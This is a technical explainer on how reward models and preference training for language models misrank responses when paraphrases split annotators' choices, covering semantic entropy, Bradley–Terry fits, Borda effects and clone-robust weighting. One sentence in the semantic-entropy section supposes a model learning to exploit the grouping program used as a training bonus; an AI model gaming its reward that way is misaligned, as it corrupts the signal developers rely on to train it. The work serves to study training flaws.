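| Test | Accuracy with plain probability | Accuracy with the correction |
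|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 53.5% |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which the correction penalises for being common. The wrong answers in HellaSwag are often strange even out of context, and dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase removes this clue that they are wrong.

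They also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the errors. COPA gives a cause and asks for the effect, or the reverse, so they reversed each question. They compared the probability of the given sentence after each answer, instead of the probability of each answer after the sentence. The model then scores the same string for both options, so wordings can't compete. In one example, the model had originally scored "it was 3 AM" much higher than "it was 3:30AM" as an explanation for a bar closing. When the question was reversed, the two scored almost equally.

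The overall scores support this explanation less than Holtzman and colleagues claim. Averaged over the eight models, accuracy was 71.9% with plain probability, 72.7% with the reversed questions and 74.8% with the correction. Removing the competition produced only about a quarter of the correction's gain, and the largest model did slightly worse on the reversed questions. They point out that the reversed questions are less naturally phrased, which could hide some of the benefit. But the correction may work partly for reasons unrelated to competing wordings.

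### How much competition there can be

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to put an upper limit on the possible effect without listing every synonym. The probability left after adding up the listed answers is the most that unlisted wordings could contribute. If it is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, competition can't have changed the model's choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, the remaining 10% can't close the 20-point gap, even if every unlisted string means "puddle".

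They applied this to six models, mostly versions of GPT-3, on three sets of questions. Listing the possible answers in the prompt and adding one solved example moved most of the probability onto those answers, and almost all of it if the model could reply with a letter. With the answers listed and two examples added, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions.

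But reducing the competition did not reliably make the models more accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose with the total probability on the listed answers for two of the stronger models and fell with it for two of the weaker ones. The weaker models did best when the prompt contained only the question, although this left the most room for competition. In a test without solved examples, showing the list of answers raised their total probability by 67 points and accuracy by 6. Adding the question raised the total probability by 3 more points and accuracy by 12.

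The correction by Holtzman and colleagues always helped when the prompt left out the answers, but it generally made the strongest models worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues find that it also introduces a new bias. An answer that fits many questions has a high probability after the neutral phrase, so the correction lowers its score. A model that chooses a letter from a list has little need for the correction. Competition remains a problem for anyone who judges a model's confidence in a free answer by the probability of one string.

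### Grouping answers by meaning

For free answers, the direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all the strings with the same meaning. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar used this idea to measure a model's uncertainty. Their measure, semantic entropy, is

−(sum of P(m)·ln P(m) over every meaning m),

where P(m) is the total probability of the strings that express m. Nobody can list all those strings, so the method samples several answers to the same question and sorts them into groups with a program.

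Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times. Four answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris", two are "The capital is Paris" and one is "Lyon". Counting each wording separately makes the model look very uncertain, although nine of its ten answers agree. Mistakes in the grouping can push the estimate in either direction:

| How the program groups the answers | Group sizes | Entropy |
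|---|---|---|
| Every wording separate | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
| Correctly, by meaning | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| "The capital is Paris" wrongly separate | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| "Lyon" wrongly merged with "Paris" | 10 | 0 |

When semantic entropy is used to decide which answers to check, merging different answers is a more dangerous mistake than separating paraphrases. Merging hides a real disagreement, while separating paraphrases leads to unnecessary checks. Even with perfect grouping, a meaning with a 5% probability will be missing from a set of ten samples about 60% of the time. Low entropy also doesn't show that an answer is right, since a model that always answers "Lyon" has an entropy of 0 even when that answer is wrong.

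Wiegreffe and colleagues call the approximation inherently noisy, and note that Kuhn and colleagues used it only to estimate uncertainty, not to improve accuracy. Choosing the meaning with the highest total probability would avoid competition between wordings, but it requires knowing every string that expresses each meaning, which is rarely possible.

Developers could also use semantic entropy as a bonus in training, much as Baram and colleagues use transition entropy. The entropy over wordings (1.28 in the example) equals the entropy over meanings (0.33) plus the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning (0.95). A bonus for the entropy over meanings alone would reward a model for giving different answers but not for paraphrasing one answer. But if the grouping program mistook some paraphrases for new meanings, training would reward the model for producing them. A program that makes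 few mistakes on ordinary text might make many more on text from a model that has learned to exploit it.

The correct grouping also depends on the question. "Bathtub" and "whirlpool bath" are equivalent answers when the question is what to use to submerge oneself in water, but not when it is which bath has jets. Some answers overlap without being equivalent. "Paris" and "France" can both correctly answer where an event took place, but "France" also covers Lyon. If the program merges "France" with both cities, Paris and Lyon end up in the same group, but if it keeps "France" separate, the model may look less certain than it is.

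## Reward models trained on choices among several responses

Paraphrases also cause problems earlier, when developers collect the choices that a reward model learns from. Annotators usually compare two responses, but some developers show them four and ask for the best one or a ranking. Software that suggests replies to a customer service agent produces similar data when it records which suggestion the agent sends. If several responses in a set are nearly the same, softmax fitted to these choices can rank the responses incorrectly, however much data there is. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) proves this for a simple model of annotators and reproduces it with a trained reward model. The paper first appeared in 2023, so the language models in its experiment are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses.

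### Two types of annotator

Xu and colleagues divide both the annotators and the responses into two types. An annotator likes all responses of their own type equally and places no value on the other type. Given a set of responses, the annotator picks at random among those of their own type, or among all of them if their type is missing. One example is political commentary, where conservative and liberal readers each want to read their own side.

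Suppose 60% of annotators are type 1, and every set contains two type 1 responses and one type 2 response. The type 1 annotators split evenly between their two responses, so the three shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Softmax can match these shares only if

exp(v₂ − v₁) = 0.4/0.3,

where v₁ and v₂ are the scores of the two types. The reward model therefore scores the minority's response higher, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the same annotators had seen one response of each type, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the model would have scored the majority's response higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. The majority loses for the same reason that two similar candidates can lose an election to a third.

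### How large a majority is safe

In practice the starting language model writes the responses, so the mix varies from set to set. Let ζ be the probability that it writes a type 1 response, n the number of responses in a set, and p the share of type 1 annotators. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward model favours type 2 whenever

p < F(ζ), where F(ζ) = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

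Only sets that contain both types of response give information about which type is better. F(ζ) is the average fraction of type 1 responses in these sets, and p is the fraction of these sets in which annotators choose a type 1 response. If the two types had equal scores, softmax would predict that p equals F(ζ). If p is less than F(ζ), the fit has to give type 1 a lower score than type 2.

With pairs, every mixed set has one response of each type, so F is 1/2 and, in this model, the reward model favours whichever type has a majority. With triples, F simplifies to (1 + ζ)/3. As sets grow, F approaches ζ. The table gives the majority required for the reward model to favour type 1.

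| Responses in a set | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 0.8 | ζ = 0.95 | ζ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 65% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 73% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 76% | 85% | 88% |

The failure is more likely when the starting model already writes what most people want, because the popular responses then divide people's choices among themselves. Xu and colleagues simulated a 60% majority that preferred type 1 responses and a starting model that wrote them 80% of the time (ζ = 0.8). With these values, sets of three lie exactly on the boundary, where chance decides which type gets the higher score, and in sets of four type 2 scores higher. As the data grew, policies trained on pairs almost always wrote type 1 responses, while those trained on larger sets almost always wrote type 2.

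The result is this extreme partly because, as the amount of data grows, their training objective gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for leaving the starting model. With a fixed penalty, the damage can be mild. Suppose the starting model writes type 1 responses 80% of the time and the reward model scores type 2 higher by ln(4/3), as in the triple above. The trained policy then writes type 1 responses 75% of the time at β = 1 and 18% of the time at β = 10.

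### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the choices themselves. It uses the fact that an optimal policy π and its reference policy π₀ together reveal the scores:

v(y) = (1/β)·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the softmax formula in place of v and adjusts π to make the choices as probable as possible. Xu and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy is the same as the one from fitting a reward model first, provided the reward model has a best fit. DPO therefore fails under the same condition, p < F(ζ).

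Another method, inclusive learning, fails even on pairs. It aims for a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences, so with a 60% majority it should write type 1 responses 60% of the time. It treats the model's own probabilities as softmax weights:

P(y | S) = π(y) / (sum of π(z) over every z in S).

In a pair with one response of each type, annotators choose type 1 with odds of 3 to 2, so the method makes each type 1 message 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 message. Suppose there are 10 possible type 1 messages and m possible type 2 messages. Type 1 then has a total probability of

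15/(15 + m).

This is 60% when m is 10, as intended, but 13% when m is 100 and 1.5% when m is 1,000. What the trained model writes therefore depends on the number of possible messages, even though that number has no effect on what people choose from a pair. DPO avoids this particular error because it divides by π₀, which already spreads each type's probability over its messages. Xu and colleagues prove that a similar failure occurs in sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the model to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one by some margin.

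They expect both methods to favour long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten, so the trained model would tend to express the longer idea even if most people preferred the shorter one. They argue this but don't test it.

### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the first failure on real text by collecting answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 mostly gave a short "no", while GPT-4 added some information about him. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one answer from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers in the second.

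GPT-4 also played the annotators. For each query, the experimenters told it either that it wanted a concise answer, with probability 0.3, or that it wanted to learn about the question. It picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both training sets. Under IIA, offering three GPT-4 answers instead of one would have tripled the odds of picking one from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of about 88%.

The reward model was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 with an added layer that turned each answer into a score. Training ran for 150 steps of 16 queries each, about three passes through the data, and the results were averaged over three runs. The test used 1,000 new pairs.

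| Training queries | Test accuracy | Answers with the higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-3.5, one GPT-4 | About 70% | GPT-4, almost always |
| One GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | Below 50% | GPT-3.5, more often than not |

An accuracy of 70% is about the highest possible here, since the simulated annotators choose GPT-4 only 70% of the time. The second result fits the two-type model, in which a set with three responses of one type and one of the other requires a majority of 75% for a correct ranking. With an 80% majority, the reward model should have ranked the answers correctly, but it would still have given odds of 1.3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

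The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reward-model training turns split choices into wrong scores. It is much weaker evidence about people, because the experimenters created the two types through their instructions. Human annotators may care about small differences among three GPT-4 answers, which would bring their choices closer to what softmax predicts. Xu and colleagues write that other questions gave similar results, but they report the results for only this one.

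Their explanation of the result also seems to contain a mistake. They imagine an annotator who chooses the concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and claim that under IIA, adding two other informative answers would raise this to 2/3. But IIA keeps the odds at 2 to 3 against each informative answer, so the probability would fall to 2/11. The 2/3 figure is correct for an inference from four answers to two. If the concise answer is chosen 2/5 of the time among four answers, and the others 1/5 each, IIA implies that it would be chosen 2/3 of the time against any one of them. This mistaken inference is the error in the reward model, so their main point still holds.

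### Rankings, and choices split into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice from a larger set into several paired choices might be more robust. Whether this works depends on which pairs the developer makes. The obvious method pairs the chosen response with each of the others. In the triple, the type 2 response then beats a given type 1 response in 40% of queries and loses to it in 30%, so the Bradley–Terry model again gives type 2 a higher reward, by ln(4/3). For random sets drawn from the starting model, the method gives the wrong type the higher reward under the same condition as before, p < F(ζ). Splitting the data this way adds no information about how annotators would choose if they saw only two responses.

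A full ranking does contain that information. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If w(a) = exp(v(a)), the probability of the ranking a, b, c is

[w(a) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c))] · [w(b) / (w(b) + w(c))].

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows how to train a language model on rankings with this formula. The formula treats each step of a ranking as a softmax choice, so it assumes IIA at every step.

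In the two-type model, each annotator ranks responses of their own type first and orders equally good ones at random. The table shows what a developer would infer from each kind of data about the triple. The true odds in a pair are 1.5 to 1 in favour of type 1.

| What annotators report | What the developer fits | Inferred odds, type 1 to type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The best of three | Softmax over all three | 0.75 |
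| The best of three | Best against each of the others, or against one at random | 0.75 |
| The best and the worst | Best against worst | 1.5 |
| A full ranking | Every pair in the ranking | 1.5 |
| A full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 2 |

Plackett–Luce makes the opposite error, favouring the type that has more responses. The type 2 response loses two softmax choices in a row when a type 1 annotator ranks it last, but wins only one when a type 2 annotator ranks it first. Type 1 responses would get a higher reward even if only 45% of annotators preferred them.

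These figures favour splitting rankings into pairs, but some recent work advises against it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, argue that separate pairs ignore the ranking's consistency and can give redundant or conflicting signals. They instead compare each response with all those ranked below it, using a formula inspired by Plackett–Luce, and report better results on reasoning and programming tasks. On such tasks, most judges should agree on the correct answer. When annotators want different things, conflicting pairs are evidence of their disagreement, which a method that removes the conflict may hide. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains simulated robots on rankings by a vision-language model, describes both options and notes that splitting a ranking keeps the data but loses its joint structure. In the two-type model, splitting corrects the odds because it loses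 that structure.

Asking annotators for the worst response as well as the best requires only one extra judgement, and in this model it works as well as a full ranking split into pairs. But it relies on annotators most disliking responses of the type they don't prefer. If they all chose the same badly written response as the worst, the developer would learn little about the two types.

### Choosing the best of N

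Many developers now build preference pairs by generating N responses, having a person or an AI judge pick the best, and pairing it with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study what the Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming that every judgement follows the same hidden reward without error. If the rejected response is a separate random draw from the starting model, the fitted scores rank all responses correctly for any N. If it comes from the same set as the best response, no exact Bradley–Terry solution exists, but as N grows, the fitted scores approach the same values as in the first case.

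With this assumption there is only one type of annotator, so paraphrases can't reverse the order. They can still distort the size of the differences. If each single response is rare, the fitted weight exp(v) of a response is proportional to

q^(N−1),

where q is the fraction of the starting model's output that is worse. Take N = 4, and suppose response A is better than 90% of the output and B is better than 50%. The fitted odds of A to B are (0.9/0.5)³, or 5.8 to 1. Now suppose the starting model changes, so that half of its output consists of paraphrases of one mediocre answer that is worse than A and better than B. A is then better than 95% of the output and B better than 25%, and the odds rise to 55 to 1, although neither response has changed.

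Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a developer can use this effect to distinguish two kinds of response more clearly, by generating more responses of intermediate quality. They also recommend larger sets when labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating responses is expensive. Larger sets are risky if annotators disagree. In the two-type model, pairing the best response with a random other one fails when p < F(ζ), and F(ζ) increases with the size of the set if most responses are type 1.

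### Larger sets can reveal disagreement

Choices among three responses also contain information that pairs lack. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, imagine a population in which half the annotators have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair then splits 50:50, as it would if nobody had any preference. If each annotator makes only one paired choice, no amount of data can distinguish this divided population from an indifferent one.

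Asking each annotator to choose once from three responses can distinguish opposing tastes from no preference. Suppose the responses differ only in formality, at −1, 0 and 1. Half the annotators value formality at 2 per unit and half at −2, and each follows softmax with β = 1. The middle response gets 12% of choices and the others 44% each, whereas annotators with no preference would give each response a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that such choices identify the full distribution of tastes, provided the score is a weighted sum of known features and the sets of responses vary enough. The sets must vary because softmax with a single type of chooser can fit the shares from one fixed set exactly, as in the example of the car and two buses.

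The training method alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on that person's choices. It then trains one language model per type with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by that probability. A further procedure combines the models into one and aims to keep the loss small for the worst-off type. This is a mixed logit for language models, so if a type has only mild preferences, paraphrases will still affect its estimated scores.

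Some recent work on larger sets keeps the single softmax. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets annotators reject every response, which gives the reward model a threshold for acceptable quality, but it still assumes independent Gumbel terms. Suppose annotators reject an answer half the time when it is shown alone, and reject all four responses half the time when shown four paraphrases of it. Fitting the model to the single-answer queries puts the answer's reward exactly at the threshold, while fitting it to the four-paraphrase queries puts each paraphrase's reward ln(4), or 1.39, below the threshold.

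### How similar the responses are in practice

The failure condition matters most when language models write many responses of one kind, and there is evidence that they do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday questions. The people differed widely in whether they preferred responses with traditional or secular values, and responses that emphasised security or self-expression. When writing in English, the models almost always gave secular responses that emphasised self-expression. On average, only 15% of a model's sets of four responses included at least one with traditional values.

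If every response were an independent draw with the same chance of being traditional, this would mean that about 96% of responses were not traditional, so ζ would be 0.96. F(ζ) would then be 73% for sets of four. A reward model fitted to choices from those sets would favour traditional responses if more than 27% of annotators wanted them. The real threshold is probably higher, because two secular responses can differ in ways annotators care about.

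Zhang and colleagues mainly address a different problem, which is that people can't choose a kind of response that is missing from the set. Their solution should help with both problems. They ask the model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. In tests with an AI judge, models fine-tuned on such sets beat the original model at expressing a chosen value about 70–90% of the time, while models fine-tuned on ordinarily sampled sets won close to half the time.

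This method was used to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices, most of them not in English. Each choice is among four responses, so anyone who fits softmax to the data should still check for near-duplicates. In the first turn of each conversation, three responses come from the method for generating diverse responses, and the fourth is a model's default response, which may resemble one of them.

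### Comparing two set sizes

A developer can check for this problem by training one reward model on pairs and another on larger sets, then comparing their rankings. The composition of the larger sets matters as much as their size. In the two-type model, if a set contains a responses of type 1 and b of type 2, the inferred odds of one type 1 response to one type 2 response are

[p/(1 − p)] · (b/a).

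With a 70% majority, as in the Oppenheimer experiment, a developer would find:

| Type 1 and type 2 responses in each set | Inferred odds if IIA holds | Inferred odds in the two-type model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 and 1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.3 | 7.0 |

The check has five steps.

1. Sort responses to the same prompts into kinds, for example by meaning or by the model that wrote them.
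2. Build pairs and sets of four from the same responses, including balanced and unbalanced sets. Assign them to annotators at random and shuffle the order of the responses.
3. Train a reward model on each format with the same settings, and repeat with several random seeds.
4. Score new pairs of responses with every model. Count how often models from different formats disagree about which response is better, and compare this with the disagreement between seeds within one format.
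5. Compare the average difference in score between the kinds as well as the rankings. With a 90% majority, the rankings would agree, but sets with three type 1 responses would still lower the odds from 9 to 3.

If pairs and balanced sets agree but unbalanced sets differ, near-duplicates are the likely cause. If the balanced sets also differ from the pairs, something else is probably involved, such as annotators reading long lists less carefully. Results from AI judges need particular caution. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that removing one of four options changed how models ranked the other three. The change was largest when the correct answer was removed, but noticeable for other options too.

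Before training, the developer can test IIA by comparing choices from pairs with choices from larger sets. If annotators pick type 1 in 70% of pairs for a single prompt, IIA predicts that they will pick a type 1 response 88% of the time from sets with three type 1 responses and one of type 2. If the true rate stays at 70%, about 60 choices in each format are enough to reject IIA 80% of the time. Pooling prompts with different majorities can create an apparent violation even if IIA holds for each prompt, so a developer with many prompts should compare the formats within each one.

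A developer who has only old choices from sets of four can sort the sets by composition, then fit the model separately to those with three responses of one kind and those with three of the other. Random sampling will have produced some of each, unless one kind is very rare. Even if the two fits agree, the check covers only the kinds the developer separated. Pairs aren't a perfect standard either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when annotators disagree, adding a response to the pool can reverse the ranking that DPO learns from pairs.

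## Paired comparisons with near-identical responses

In the two-type model of annotators, the reward model agreed with the majority when annotators compared two responses at a time. This can fail when there are three or more kinds of response and annotators rank them differently. Near-copies can't split the vote when only two responses are compared, but they do affect how often each answer is compared with the others. If one answer appears in ten wordings, annotators compare the other answers with it ten times as often, so those comparisons have more influence on the other answers' scores.

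### Average win rates and the Borda count

Suppose a developer compares every pair of responses equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate score r for each response. The best fit makes the predicted wins equal the recorded ones. For every response y,

average over z of P(y beats z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the predicted chance of winning with a score advantage of d. Both averages run over the whole list, and y counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side increases with r(y) and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

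The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments. The resulting order is the same as that of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Fitting a reward model to paired choices is therefore close to running a Borda election among the responses.

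Voting theorists have long known that adding copies of a candidate can change the winner of a Borda election. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The table shows how often each response wins, in percent, before and after the developer adds an exact copy of A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Against the copy of A | New total |
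|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65 | 40 | 105 | 50 | 155 |
| B | 35 | – | 75 | 110 | 35 | 145 |
| C | 60 | 25 | – | 85 | 60 | 145 |

At first, B has the highest fitted score, 0.07 above A and 0.34 above C. Adding a copy of A puts both A and the copy 0.10 above B and C, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

Copying a response doesn't always help it. If the developer adds three copies of A instead of one, the totals are 255 for A, 215 for B and 265 for C. C leads because it usually beats A. If the developer adds one copy of B instead, A leads with 170 to B's 160.

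Adding copies would not change the scores if the Bradley–Terry model fitted the original comparisons exactly. A copy of A adds B's recorded win rate against A to one side of the equation for B and the predicted win rate to the other. If the two rates are equal, the old scores still solve the equation. In the example, the fitted scores predict that B beats A 52% of the time, but the recorded rate is 35%, so the copy lowers B's score. They predict that C beats A 43% of the time, but the recorded rate is 60%, so the copy raises C's score.

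If all annotators share the same rewards and choose by softmax, the recorded and predicted rates agree, and adding copies has no effect once there is enough data. When annotators have different rewards, their combined choices usually break the product rule, so no set of scores can match the recorded rate for every pair.

Some developers replace the percentages with the majority's choice in each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which counts each response's majority wins. The change doesn't solve the problem. In the example, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. After the developer adds the copy of A, C wins two contests and leads.

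### Robustness to approximate clones

Merging exact copies before training would prevent these reversals, but language models rarely write the same long answer twice. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define a condition for near-duplicates. They represent each response by a list of numbers, such as an embedding from a language model, so that any two responses have a distance between them. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every list of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a new response within ε of an old one has two results:

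- the new response and its neighbour get scores that differ by at most δ;
- no old response's score changes by more than δ.

The condition applies when the recorded win rates equal those of the whole population. With less data, adding a paraphrase also adds votes, which may be a good reason to change the scores. The usual condition in voting theory, independence of clones, covers only the winner, whereas this one covers every score.

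Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning fails the condition, using three types of annotator who each choose by softmax. Each type values one response at ln(100), one at ln(10) and one at 0:

| | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Total win rate | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln(100) | ln(10) | 0 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | ln(10) | 0 | ln(100) | 1.50 | 2.14 |
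| c | 0 | ln(100) | ln(10) | 1.41 | 1.91 |

These totals count each response as tying with itself. Response c comes last with and without the copy, but adding the copy moves first place from a to b. Every annotator here satisfies Luce's condition, so the failure comes entirely from combining people who disagree.

### Giving less weight to crowded regions

Their solution is to give each response a weight that shrinks when similar responses are nearby. Let 𝒮 be the space of all possible responses. The weight w(x) is the share of 𝒮 that lies closer to x than to any other response on the list. The weighted fit then chooses the scores that minimise

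−(sum over pairs x, y of w(x)·w(y)·P(x beats y)·ln σ(r(x) − r(y))) + (λ/2)·(sum over x of w(x)·r(x)²).

The last term, with λ above 0, keeps the scores finite. The weighted fit orders responses by their weighted average win rate, so beating a response in a crowded region counts for less than beating an isolated one. If the responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the order is the same as in the standard fit.

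Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a unit square. The responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, because some points in the square that were closest to the other responses are now closest to the copy. This gain approaches zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

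The proof that the weighted fit is robust turns the old fitting problem into the new one in three steps. It first replaces the old weights with the new ones, assigning the copy's weight to the original as well. It then splits the original into two responses with identical win rates, which changes no scores. Finally, it replaces the copy's win rates with its real, slightly different ones. The first and last steps each move the scores by at most a constant multiple of √ε, so halving the guaranteed limit on the change requires a paraphrase four times as close.

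That multiple depends on the list and is large if any response on it has a tiny weight, so the guarantee is weakest where near-duplicates are already common. Halpern and colleagues state the condition with a single ε that works for every list, which is more than the 2025 proof establishes.

The proof also assumes that preferences vary smoothly, meaning that for some fixed K, no annotator's rewards for two responses differ by more than K times the distance between them. Adding "not" to a response, as in the nurse's two instructions, may barely change its embedding but greatly change its value. K would then have to be very large, and the guarantee would be too weak to be of much use for realistic paraphrases.

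The proof also assumes that every pair has been compared often enough to know its win rate. But developers often generate two new responses for each comparison, so each response appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has many comparisons.

Even with perfect data, the weighted scores needn't equal people's average rewards. Suppose everyone values b above a by 0.69. Annotators then choose a in one-third of comparisons. They also choose a in one-third of comparisons if half of them value b above a by 6.91 and the other half value a above b by 0.69, but b's average advantage is then 3.11. Procaccia and colleagues use pairs of populations like these to prove that no method can always recover the average from paired choices.

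### Descriptions of Paris

To test the weighted fit on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model also played the annotators. It was told which topic it really liked, which mildly interested it and which didn't interest it at all:

| Annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
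| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The experiment used two sets of 1,000 comparisons. The second set added descriptions focused on restaurants, a topic nearly identical to food. Small neural networks were trained on each set, with and without the weights, and the results were averaged over 20 runs.

With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the first set and art had the highest in the second, while the weighted fit put romance first in both. The Borda count predicts the standard fit's reversal. If annotators always follow their rankings, romance starts with 110 points, art with 100 and food with 90. Adding the restaurants gives romance 40 more points and art 70 more, so art leads by 170 to 150.

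The experiment shows that the reversal can happen with real text and a trained network. As in the Oppenheimer experiment, however, the annotators' preferences came from their instructions. Procaccia and colleagues say that their result does not show how common such cases are. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might mix all three topics.

The weights may also be unreliable because of how they were estimated. Each embedding had 1,500 coordinates, and the estimate used 100,000 random points from a cube in that space. Almost all of those points are far from every real description, so which description is nearest may have little to do with its topic. Sampling from a smaller region around the real descriptions gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

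### Deciding which responses are close

The weights depend on how the developer measures distance. Suppose that in the worked example A is a paragraph, its copy is a list with the same content, and B and C are both tables. The next table gives the weighted average win rates under three measures, assuming that each measure divides the weight equally among groups of responses and then equally within each group.

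| What the measure compares | Weights of A, copy, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 51.7% | **53.3%** | 45.0% |
| Content and format, so no two are close | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | **51.3%** | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Format only | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 50.8% | 44.2% | **52.5%** |

Each measure ranks a different response first, even though the annotators and comparisons are the same. Only the first measure gives the same result as before the copy was added. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the weighted fit removes much of the need to find duplicates, but that the developer must still specify when two responses count as close. They also note that the weights depend on the choice of 𝒮. If 𝒮 includes a large region of nonsense, an isolated nonsensical answer can get more weight than a sensible one.

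A developer could object that frequent responses should have more weight. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the chance that it beats a random draw from the responses used for comparison. If the comparison responses come from the current language model, a high score means that people would often prefer this response to what the model writes. If half of the model's answers are versions of A, it seems reasonable for half of the comparisons to involve versions of A.

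This argument is stronger when the frequencies reflect what users will see, and weaker when they come from filtering or from someone adding paraphrases to enlarge the data. It also applies only to the model as it was before training. If the model writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each, A has the highest score. But if training makes the model write A every time, 60% of annotators would prefer C to A.

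According to the survey, the analysis is also limited by the Borda result's assumption that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates all scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a restricted model, such as a weighted sum of fixed features, is fitted to the comparisons and scores two responses in the wrong order even though every annotator prefers the same one. Correcting for copies doesn't address this error.

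### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) examined how an extra option affects a trained policy. They used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. Two-fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the rest ranked blue first, then red, then green.

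The RLHF policy almost always named blue, the majority's choice, when the data included only red and blue, but it almost always named red when green was also an option. The Borda count explains the change, because among five such people red wins 7 paired contests, blue 6 and green 2. Voting theorists would call red and green clones because everyone ranks green directly below red. The reversal is so complete partly because the experimenters switched off the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

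Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates IIA, by which they mean Arrow's condition from voting theory. Xu and colleagues say that RLHF satisfies IIA, but they mean Luce's condition, so both claims are right.

They propose replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. If one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. No response does so in the worked example, because A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. The maximal lottery gives 50% to A, 20% to B and 30% to C. Each response breaks even on average against one drawn with these probabilities. For example, A's average margin is 0.2 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 0.

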